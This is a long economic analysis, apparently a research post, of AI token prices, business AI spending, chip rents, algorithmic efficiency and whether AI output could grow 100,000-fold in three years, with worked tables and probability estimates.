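The Ramp AI Index has a similar mismatch over a shorter period, in the opposite direction. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October, spending rose 8.9 per cent and token use rose 37.1 per cent, which implies that the price fell 21 per cent, but Ramp's published price fell 27 per cent. The split between companies also differs. Multiplying price by volume puts Anthropic's sales at 2.1 times OpenAI's in the week ending 23 October, while Ramp's spending shares put them at 1.7 times. The spending series probably includes charges that the price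 series leaves out. Spending divided by tokens is the safer price to use in calculations.

Tunguz compares the growth in use with the published fall in price and gets an elasticity of 4.3. Using the 58 per cent fall instead gives 2.8. An elasticity measures the effect of price alone, but over that year models also got better, companies learned to use coding agents, and new customers arrived, so neither figure is a true elasticity. If the true elasticity were 1.1, the 58 per cent fall in price would have raised use 2.6-fold, and everything else would have raised it another 4.3-fold.

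Spending also grew quickly when prices weren't falling. Tunguz puts the average price in November 2026 at 46 per cent of its January 2025 level. Since the price was about 56 cents in October, the January 2025 price was roughly $1.20, about the same as the $1.22 that Phillips gives for Ramp's peak in late February 2026. (Ramp must have calculated its earlier figure of $2.50 for March 2025 differently.) Ramp's spring report (2026) said average monthly token spending had grown 13-fold since January 2025. Price cuts can't explain that growth, because the average price had barely changed.

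### Measured elasticities

Measuring how demand responds to price properly requires holding the model fixed. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) comes close by using data from OpenRouter, where several companies sell access to the same open model. The researchers compared day-to-day changes in each company's price with changes in its token sales and found elasticities just above 1.

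That overstates the whole market's short-run response, because some customers just move to the cheapest seller of the same model. It may understate the long-run response, because designing a new product around cheaper tokens takes more than a day. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a short-run Jevons effect is unlikely across the market. Using data from the same marketplace, a16z also found that demand was inelastic overall, although people used some very cheap models for far more tasks.

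In the long run, companies could respond to falling prices by leaving agents running around the clock. American businesses don't appear to be doing this yet. Agents running nonstop would do a seventh of their work, or 14 per cent, on Sundays. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions.

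### Spending levels off

According to Phillips, token spending by Ramp's customers was flat in August and September while token use kept rising. Kharazian found that spending rose 1.65 per cent in October and 0.6 per cent in November, when spending on Anthropic's models rose 5.5 per cent and spending on OpenAI's fell 6.2 per cent. If only price had changed, flat spending would mean an elasticity of 1. Models were also improving, so the response to price alone may have been weaker.

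The heaviest users matter most because 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Ramp first reported that the median firm in this group cut its monthly spending per employee by 9.7 per cent in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Its index now puts the figure at $8,568 for August and $9,568 for September, and Kharazian puts it at $10,200 for October. Much of the reported August cut was probably due to missing data. Spending per employee fell in November among both typical firms and the heaviest users, though Thanksgiving may have contributed. Kharazian nevertheless told Phillips at the end of the month that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest.

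Some slowing in spending growth is normal as a customer matures. In its first year of buying AI, a typical firm on Ramp increases its spending by 23.6 per cent a month, or nearly 13-fold a year. By the eighteenth month, growth has slowed to 6.8 per cent a month, which would still more than double spending in a year.

### Anthropic's revenue and costs

Anthropic's results look much stronger than Ramp's data. According to Tunguz, the company's securities filing reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, 13.6 times as much as a year earlier. Sacra reports that third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times the company's compute and infrastructure expense of $9.86 billion. That implies revenue of about $17 billion, more than in the whole first half.

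Ramp's data can miss much of this, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces and Ramp's records also leave out many contracts that large companies sign directly. A quarterly total also doesn't show changes within the quarter, so rapid growth up to July could have produced a very good third quarter even if sales were flat afterwards.

Tunguz takes Anthropic's record as evidence of an elasticity well above 1. In November 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4.5, which lowered the cost per task, and quarterly sales growth rose from 48 to 132 per cent. But Opus 4.5 was also a better model, so some of the new customers would have come at the old price.

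After paying for compute, Anthropic had 52 cents of each dollar of revenue left in the second quarter, when revenue was 2.08 times compute expense, and 42 cents in the third. It attributed the decline mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute that it had to buy at higher prices. These aren't gross margins, because the expense includes training and research. The third quarter's net loss of $23.3 billion isn't a good measure of the business either, since $21.9 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing. Operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months.

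The effect of Anthropic's own price cuts is uncertain. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch article, estimates that the cuts reduced the company's revenue growth by about $600 million. If that's right, higher chip prices have hurt Anthropic more than lower token prices have.

### Cheaper tokens on more expensive chips

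Tunguz reports that rents at specialised cloud companies rose 48 per cent over the past year, and CoreWeave charges 30 to 50 per cent more when customers renew their leases. Meanwhile, an index of token prices by the data company Silicon Data fell 54 per cent from its peak of $2.07 per million tokens in late May.

Different kinds of competition set the two prices. AI companies bid against each other for chips that factories can't produce any faster, which pushes rents up. They also compete for customers who can easily leave. Kharazian told Phillips that billions of dollars of business spending can move between providers after a new release. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent, and Anthropic also cut prices. In roughly the five weeks after 1 August, the average price customers paid fell 38 per cent at OpenAI and 22 per cent at Anthropic, according to Roytburg.

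Open models add to the pressure on prices even though few businesses buy them. They account for about 1 per cent of AI spending on Ramp, excluding models that companies run themselves. Kharazian compares them to low-cost airlines, which limit what big carriers can charge even on routes where those carriers still fly most passengers. Demirer and colleagues found open models about 90 per cent cheaper than closed ones of similar measured intelligence, yet open models never held 30 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter for long. Customers evidently value qualities that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability or a familiar brand.

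With chip rents up 48 per cent and token prices down by half, a company has to get three times as many tokens from each chip-hour to keep the same margin. This is easier than it sounds, because part of the fall in the average price comes from agents rereading cached text, which also costs far less to process. Anthropic's figures suggest that margins are under pressure but have not collapsed.

### Could computing become ten times as expensive?

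Chip rents could rise much further if the same chips did more valuable work. Suppose an AI company's revenue keeps growing tenfold a year while its computing capacity grows threefold. Each unit of capacity then has to earn 3.3 times as much as it did the year before. The company can get part of that increase by moving chips from research to inference, but only once. It can also get part from higher margins, but if the price of computing stayed the same, a company with a 50 per cent margin would need 85 per cent after one year and 95.5 per cent after two. Rivals with models nearly as good would undercut it long before then. If revenue still kept growing that fast, chip owners could take a large share of it by raising rents.

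Human pay sets a rough ceiling on the rent for a chip that could do the same work. A software engineer at $120 an hour costs $240,000 for a 2,000-hour year. Renting an H100 at $2.35 an hour costs about $20,600 for a full year. If one H100 could run a model that replaced one engineer, its owner could charge ten times today's rent and the chip would still cost less than the engineer.

Expensive chips would also favour the best models. Suppose a weak model needs three chip-hours for a job and a strong one needs one. The strong model saves $4 if a chip-hour costs $2, and $40 if it costs $20. Its developer could then charge up to $40 extra for the job, and a new competitor with an inefficient model would find it hard to catch up.

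Millions of extra engineers might make each one less valuable. Economists generally find that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, because a larger workforce specialises and creates new kinds of work, but that happened over decades and involved far fewer workers. If chip purchases triple again in 2027, the world will have about 180 million H100 equivalents by the end of that year, or six for every human software engineer.

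Past predictions of scarcity also give reason for doubt. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the decade, and lost when producers found more metal and users found substitutes. But Ehrlich would have won in some other decades. Chip supply also responds more slowly than mining (see the section on hardware), and advanced chips have no good substitute.

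Better algorithms are probably the bigger obstacle to a tenfold rise in rents, because they act like extra chips. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and algorithms cut the computing needed for a given job by a factor of three each year, the amount of work that all chips can do grows about tenfold a year. Demand for that work would have to grow even faster to keep pushing rents up. It may well have done so in the first half of 2026, when coding agents took off, but rents would rise tenfold only after several more years of such growth.

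### Could models become a commodity?

Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst, by contrast argues in *Ways to think about token pricing* that frontier models are on course to become low-margin infrastructure, with most of the profit going to companies that build products on them. Several companies train similar models on similar data with similar results, and none has found an advantage that keeps the others out. Meta and Elon Musk's company both returned to the top group within six months.

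Evans compares AI to mobile data. Traffic has grown by several orders of magnitude in 20 years, and mobile networks now earn about a trillion dollars a year, but their share prices have stayed flat because companies further up the chain captured the value. He thinks this is a better parallel than the fibre-optic cables of the dotcom boom, because fibre was mostly a one-off cost and was laid far ahead of demand, while mobile networks and AI companies have to keep buying equipment as use grows.

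Chip manufacturing is a less gloomy parallel. The cost of a leading factory rose until only TSMC remained at the frontier. TSMC has good margins, but its profit of $53 billion last year was less than half of Apple's. Evans says that no one can predict the result from these analogies. He claims that model companies will gain lasting pricing power only if something changes, such as fewer competitors, products that get better as more people use them, or new regulation of open models.

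Evidence from OpenRouter supports him on competition. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that a frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer models from other developers take about four-fifths of what it loses. The market grew about twelvefold in a typical model's first year, so the median frontier model still on sale after that year earned roughly as much as before. But a developer that stopped training would soon fall behind. Reported gross margins of 40 to 50 per cent on inference exclude the cost of training, which Evans says is still far more than the companies earn.

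OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, so Zhang and colleagues' rates are probably too fast for large companies with negotiated contracts. Ramp's customers also seem more consistent in preferring high-quality models. Models priced above $15 per million output tokens rise from 25 per cent of a firm's AI spending at the start to 64 per cent by its twenty-first month.

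Computing rents can be high while margins on models are low. Evans expects the shortage to ease. If rents keep rising after the data centres planned for 2027 open, and uses other than coding become as lucrative as coding, the case for much more expensive computing gets stronger. Falling rents would support Evans's view, especially if model companies had to pass the savings on to customers. The price gap between the best model and the next best would be the most useful measure, because a gap that lasted longer than a few months would show that a developer had pricing power.

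The evidence on models favours Evans for now, while chips will probably stay expensive for another year or two. Neither outcome makes a 100,000-fold increase in paid use easy. More expensive computing would slow the fall in token prices, and commodity pricing could greatly increase token use without generating the $2 trillion in revenue that Gartner says investors need.

### Who gets what

AI spending is extremely uneven. In September the median firm paying for AI spent $15.70 per employee, while the median firm among Ramp's top 1 per cent spent about 600 times as much. Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Customer service's share rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October, but Kharazian expects customer service teams to choose cheaper, faster models.

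Companies increasingly use quotas to limit how much AI each employee can use. Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month, Fortune (2026) reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called companies' worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

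*TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) describes SemiAnalysis's conversations with more than 50 corporate customers. Monthly spending limits ranged from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars. Some employees at an aerospace manufacturer used up the $250 limit in four days, and the company switched off Claude Opus 4.8. A travel technology company kept Opus available but made the cheaper Sonnet the default. Some employees elsewhere drafted their ideas in Microsoft's unmetered Copilot before using tokens on a better model.

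Most employees never reach their caps, and SemiAnalysis expected OpenAI and Anthropic to keep adding API revenue at the same monthly pace. Anthropic's third quarter fits that forecast better than Ramp's flat spending does. The caps still affect token use because they restrict the employees who would otherwise use the most.

Companies don't always buy the best model they can afford. A month after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it made up only 6 per cent of the Anthropic tokens that businesses bought and 11.4 per cent of their spending on Anthropic's models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Ramp concludes that Fable 5's extra performance wasn't worth its price to most businesses. GPT-5.6 Sol cost half as much and was good enough. Cheaper alternatives like this make good models more widely accessible than the very best ones, and they limit how much a developer can charge for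 a slightly better model.

If chip rents rise, the least valuable uses will disappear first. A job that takes half a chip-hour costs about $1.20 at today's H100 rent and nearly $12 at ten times that rent. A company would still pay $12 to fix a serious software bug, but few people would pay that much for a short entertainment video. Free services would shrink too, unless advertising covered the cost. Better algorithms could bring such uses back by reducing the chip time they need.

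Lenders face the opposite risk. Roytburg reports that Morgan Stanley has identified up to $300 billion of bonds that could be vulnerable if token prices fall. The bonds finance specialised cloud companies, some of which borrowed to build data centres before they had tenants. Suppose such a company collects $100 in rent, pays $20 for electricity and staff, and owes its lenders $60. It has $20 left. If its tenants earn too little from tokens and rents fall by 30 per cent, it is $10 short, even with every chip in use.

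## Three-year projections and their uncertainty

The simplest way to project AI use is to extend a past trend, but the result depends heavily on which period the forecaster uses. Google's token count rose about 50-fold in the year to spring 2025. Three more years at that rate would have meant a 125,000-fold increase. Growth slowed to 7-fold the following year, and three years at that rate would mean a 343-fold increase.

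Trends also change when the technology does. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 6 points a year for models that don't reason before they answer, and 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Anyone who extended the earlier trend would have expected less than half the actual progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested several curves on four measures of progress. Three measures showed acceleration, but more than one curve fitted each of them well, so the analysts couldn't determine the new growth rate precisely.

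Total revenue growth can speed up even when no individual company's growth does. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual pace of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose. This effect ends once Anthropic accounts for most of the total.

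Gartner worked backwards from the revenue that investors need. This method can show that an investment depends on implausible growth, but readers easily mistake the result for a prediction. The result also depends heavily on the assumed price per token.

Learning curves describe how mass-produced goods tend to get cheaper by about the same percentage each time total production doubles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. That is a fall of about 27 per cent per doubling. If tokens followed the same curve, a 100,000-fold increase in total production would cut the price from 68 cents to about a third of a cent per million, still 17 times the price that Gartner's estimate implies. The curve also doesn't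 show whether AI would take three years or thirty to grow that much. Solar power took nearly half a century.

### Counting the same gain twice

Most very large projections multiply separate factors, such as chips, software and prices. The usual mistake is to count the gains from better chips twice, because falling prices already reflect them.

Multiplying growth in computing capacity by the fall in the price of AI work can count hardware improvements twice. Suppose a company spends $100 million every year renting chips, and next year the price of a given piece of AI work falls tenfold. The company can then do ten times as much work for the same money. Part of the price fall comes from new chips that do 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, so the company's computing capacity also grows 1.4-fold. A forecaster who multiplies the two figures gets 14 times as much work instead of ten. Repeated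 each year for three years, this mistake inflates the result by a factor of 2.7.

A forecaster can avoid this by multiplying either the fall in price by the growth in spending, or the growth in computing capacity by the improvement in algorithms alone. Margins need the same care, because a seller that halves its price by giving up profit makes AI work cheaper without increasing the amount its chips can do.

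### Twenty-five times as many AI workers each year

Quality-adjusted output comes closer than any other quantity in this debate to growing 100,000-fold in three years. It rises with both the number of chips and model efficiency, and it measures what the chips could produce, regardless of demand.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate something very similar, the number of AI workers of a given ability that the world's chips could run. They want to know how soon AI research effort could overtake human research effort, which grows about 4 per cent a year. They multiply two factors:

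- *Inference efficiency* improves 10-fold a year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by March 2025 a better model cost about 4 cents.
- *Inference compute* grows 2.5-fold a year.

Together these give 25-fold growth a year, or 15,625-fold over three years. That is about a sixth of 100,000.

The efficiency factor is a rough estimate. A 500-fold fall in price between late 2022 and March 2025 is about 15-fold a year, but it starts from the early price of a new product and relies on MMLU, a test on which small models soon scored well. MacAskill and Moorhouse also support the 10-fold figure by pointing to effective training compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms), which was growing more than 10-fold a year. They assume that each doubling of effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given ability.

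They also mention a higher figure of 75-fold growth a year, or about 420,000-fold over three years. This multiplies the 25-fold rate by three to include improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching models to use tools, which Anthropic informally estimated are worth another threefold a year. But the price comparison already uses finished models, with those improvements built in. The extra factor of three is valid only if the 10-fold figure comes from training compute alone.

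The table corrects the double counting and updates the factors with the hardware and efficiency estimates from earlier sections.

| Version | Growth in computing per year | Efficiency gain per year | Output after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.5 times | 10 times | 15,625 times |
| Cheaper chips counted only once | 2.5 times | 7.1 times | 5,700 times |
| The same, with Epoch AI's rate for hardware | 3.4 times | 7.1 times | 14,300 times |
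| Epoch AI's hardware, with Gundlach and colleagues' rate for algorithms | 3.4 times | 3 times | 1,060 times |
| The same algorithms, with chip purchases slowing after 2027 | 2.3 times | 3 times | 330 times |

Faster hardware growth almost cancels the correction for double counting, so the published estimate looks reasonable if efficiency improves about sevenfold a year. A threefold annual rate is better supported because it comes from many more models and excludes the effect of competition on prices, but it predates most of the progress of 2026.

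In MacAskill and Moorhouse's moderate scenario for the next decade, growth in AI research effort slows from 25-fold to about 12-fold a year, which would be 1,700-fold over three years. In their rapid scenario, it rises to 50-fold a year, or 125,000-fold over three years, but only because AI speeds up the improvement of its own software.

### If each task takes more inference

Making models more efficient doesn't necessarily let developers run more copies of the best one. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research institute GovAI, argues that developers may get new abilities mainly by letting models use more inference on each task. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that the chips needed to train a frontier model can later run millions of copies of it. If inference per task rises 100-fold, chips that could have run two million copies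 can run only 20,000.

If that hundredfold rise happened over three years, the number of copies would grow 156-fold instead of 15,625-fold. Ord expects the rise to reduce the initial impact of human-level AI, which might cost more than human workers for a while.

The average task probably won't need that much. Ord notes that users can spend 1,000 times as much inference on a hard maths problem as on a simple one. If one task in a hundred took 1,000 times as much inference as before and the rest stayed the same, the average would rise only 11-fold. The gains from extra inference also tend to level off after a few orders of magnitude.

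Epoch AI replies that the inference needed for a given result soon falls, as described in the section on finished tasks. At 5- to 10-fold a year, that decline would offset a hundredfold increase in two to three years. But the 25-fold estimate already includes the decline, and developers can't use the same efficiency gain both to offset longer reasoning and to run more copies.

Quality-adjusted output avoids Ord's objection because it holds the quality of the work fixed. A company can keep running last year's model on last year's jobs, however much inference the newest model uses. The objection matters more for MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, because AI systems good enough to replace human researchers would probably be among the newest and most compute-intensive models.

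### Training efficiency and inference efficiency

If hardware grows 3.4-fold a year, everything else has to contribute about 13.7-fold a year for output to grow 100,000-fold in three years. Doubling the share of chips used for inference over that period would lower this only to about 10.8-fold a year. Nearly all of the remaining growth would have to come from better algorithms, whose measured rate of improvement is about threefold a year.

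Some published rates of algorithmic progress are much higher, but they mostly describe training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Ho and colleagues (2025) developed a way to put models and benchmarks on a single scale, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* summarises the result for about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. Each year, developers need about a sixth of the training compute they needed the year before to reach the same capability.

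Cutting training compute sixfold doesn't necessarily make models six times cheaper to run. For example, a new method might let a developer train a model of the same size on a sixth of the text. Training would take a sixth as much computing, but the finished model would need as much arithmetic per token as before.

Some of the saving in training compute usually carries over to inference. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training text. If a developer splits a sixfold saving evenly between the two, the model shrinks by the square root of six, so the arithmetic per token falls by a factor of about 2.4. Developers can do better by training a small model for longer or on the output of a larger one, so MacAskill and Moorhouse's one-for-one rule might hold, though they call it very rough.

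*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a still higher estimate, that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year for models released from 2023 to 2025. A commenter on the post objected that the result depends largely on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with far less.

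Anthropic's latest figures also show rapid progress in training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set records, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, credits better algorithms. This is good evidence that developers can improve models without larger and larger training runs, but the figures don't show what the models cost to run.

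Data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also show how capability can rise without making work cheaper. The paper discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Reinforcement learning can produce gains like these, but it often makes answers longer, as in Ord's test of Sonnet 3.7.

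### Could AI speed up its own improvement?

AI systems increasingly help with the research that makes models more efficient. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

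If progress went twice as fast, two years of improvement would happen in one, so the yearly gain would be squared, from threefold to ninefold. The table shows the effect of several speed-ups on the threefold rate, with hardware assumed to grow 3.4-fold a year.

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Efficiency gain per year | Output after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 times | 1,060 times |
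| 1.4 times as fast | 4.7 times | 4,000 times |
| Twice as fast | 9 times | 28,700 times |
| 2.4 times as fast | 13.7 times | 100,000 times |
| 3 times as fast | 27 times | 774,000 times |

A speed-up only slightly larger than METR's estimate would therefore be enough if it applied to inference efficiency and lasted all three years, but neither condition is safe to assume.

METR measured scores on a capability index, which can rise while the cost of a fixed job falls no faster than before. The estimated speed-up also depends on which developers are included and which measure is used. It was 1.9 in the main analysis, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but 1.4 when models from every developer were included. Radar Digital reports that METR estimated OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling 4 to 10 times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but OpenAI's capability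 scores sped up much less.

The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is also disputed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2026) points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, before coding agents could help much with research. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. If AI-assisted research had added a second doubling for the whole industry, the best scores should now be rising four times as fast as before 2024. They aren't, so Anthropic may have got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. In that case the faster pace could continue, but there would be little reason to expect it to double again.

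METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year. These judgments make it less likely that the speed-up had a purely one-off cause, but they don't cover the last two years of a three-year forecast.

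Over only three years, growth depends heavily on when AI starts to speed up its own progress. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites an estimate by Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought that AI would most likely compress three years of progress into one. If efficiency normally triples each year, the number of AI workers that fit on the same chips would rise 27-fold in that year, for example from 10 million to 270 million. With one such year and two normal ones, efficiency would improve 243-fold. If hardware also grew 3.4-fold a year, output would rise about 9,600-fold. With two such years, it would rise about 86,000-fold.

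Research may also run into diminishing returns. For AI to keep accelerating its own software, each doubling of research effort must at least double software performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance of this. Researchers also need chips for experiments, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" in AI research. A company that moved its research chips to inference to sell more tokens would give up some of the future efficiency gains that this forecast relies on.

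### A calculation in powers of ten

The illustrative calculation below combines these uncertainties. Growth factors multiply, so their powers of ten add, and a 100,000-fold increase requires the powers to total 5. The inputs are judgements about the next three years, and other forecasters could reasonably choose different ones. The range is one standard deviation either way, which should contain the true value about two-thirds of the time.

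| Factor | Powers of ten | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.6 ± 0.2 | 40 times (25 to 63) |
| Efficiency | 2.0 ± 0.6 | 100 times (25 to 400) |
| Share of chips used for inference | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 1.6 times (1.3 to 2) |
| Total | 3.8 | 6,300 times |

The hardware figure assumes growth continues at 3.4-fold a year. Efficiency gains of threefold a year would reach 100-fold in three years if progress were 1.4 times as fast, which is METR's figure with all developers included.

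If the three errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is:

√(0.2² + 0.6² + 0.1²) = 0.64

A total of 5 is 1.2, or 1.87 standard deviations, above the middle estimate. On a bell curve, the chance of exceeding it is about 3 per cent. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the standard deviations add up to 0.9, so a total of 5 is 1.33 standard deviations above the middle estimate and the chance of exceeding it rises to 9 per cent.

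Some of the errors are probably correlated. If AI makes more money than expected, companies can buy more chips and pay for more research. Some algorithms also work much better at larger scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a sparse model design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and 4-fold in one with 100,000 times as much compute. If hardware grew more slowly than expected, developers would miss some of those gains too, although Davidson thinks this would probably not slow AI-driven progress much.

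Other errors could offset each other. A shortage of chips gives developers a stronger reason to use computing more efficiently, and moving chips to inference slows research. If the errors in hardware and efficiency had a correlation of −0.5, the chance would fall to about 1 per cent.

The efficiency assumption matters most. The table shows results for different middle values of this assumption, with the same ranges. In the last column, hardware also grows only 12-fold, roughly what would happen between the end of 2026 and the end of 2029 if chip purchases slowed after 2027.

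| Efficiency gain per year | Middle estimate of growth in output | Chance of exceeding 100,000 times, errors independent | Errors move together | Errors independent, slower hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1,700 times | 0.3% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 4.6 times | 6,300 times | 3% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 6 times | 13,600 times | 9% | 17% | 2% |
| 9 times | 46,000 times | 30% | 35% | 10% |
| 10 times | 63,000 times | 38% | 41% | 14% |

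Mistaking the sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency for a gain in inference efficiency would raise the estimated chance of hundred-thousandfold growth in AI use from 3 to 9 per cent. Slower hardware growth would cut the 3 per cent estimate to less than half a per cent. Limits on wafers, power and money all suggest a slowdown, so the main calculation probably overestimates hardware growth.

The forecast may be too confident about efficiency. Widening that range from 0.6 to 1.0 would raise the chance of a 100,000-fold increase from 3 to 12 per cent without changing the middle estimate. A single bell curve also fits the disagreement badly, because AI-driven research either keeps accelerating progress or it doesn't. If a forecaster gives a one-in-four chance to efficiency gains of 9-fold a year and otherwise expects 3-fold, the overall chance of a 100,000-fold increase is about 8 per cent,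 nearly all of it from the faster case.

These probabilities apply only to the amount of computing that chips could do. Total spending is far less likely to rise 100,000-fold, and token counts also depend on how many tokens each task takes and how many tasks people want done.

### How past forecasts turned out

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most but still predicted that the best FrontierMath score would reach 32 per cent by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 per cent by September.

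Forecasts of AI's effect on research have also been too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Forecasters' errors have varied greatly with what they were predicting. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July, so the forecast was too low but of the right order of magnitude. Dean's 2025 forecast of the world's chips was within about 10 per cent of the actual figure at the end of that year. Dell's original forecast of token use was too low by a factor of at least 135.

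By contrast, anyone who expected the price of GPT-4-level performance to keep falling 40-fold a year was too optimistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse seem to have underestimated hardware growth, which has been faster than the 2.5-fold a year they assumed for inference, and overestimated algorithmic progress, for which the best estimates are well below their 10-fold efficiency gain.

This record is a good reason to widen the range for efficiency and perhaps raise its middle value, but hardware forecasts don't need the same correction. For a 100,000-fold increase in output to be as likely as not, the middle estimate of 6,300-fold would have to be too low by a factor of 16. Dell's token forecast was off by more than that, but agents can inflate a token count by rereading the same text, which doesn't add to quality-adjusted output.

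Forecasters can find out before 2029 whether efficiency is improving fast enough. Epoch AI reports that, in tests on simulated data, Ho and colleagues' method reliably detected a doubling in the pace of capability gains within two to three months. Inference efficiency needs a separate test, such as measuring the computing required to finish a fixed set of jobs. If efficiency improved 13.7-fold a year, the computing required would fall by almost three-quarters every six months.
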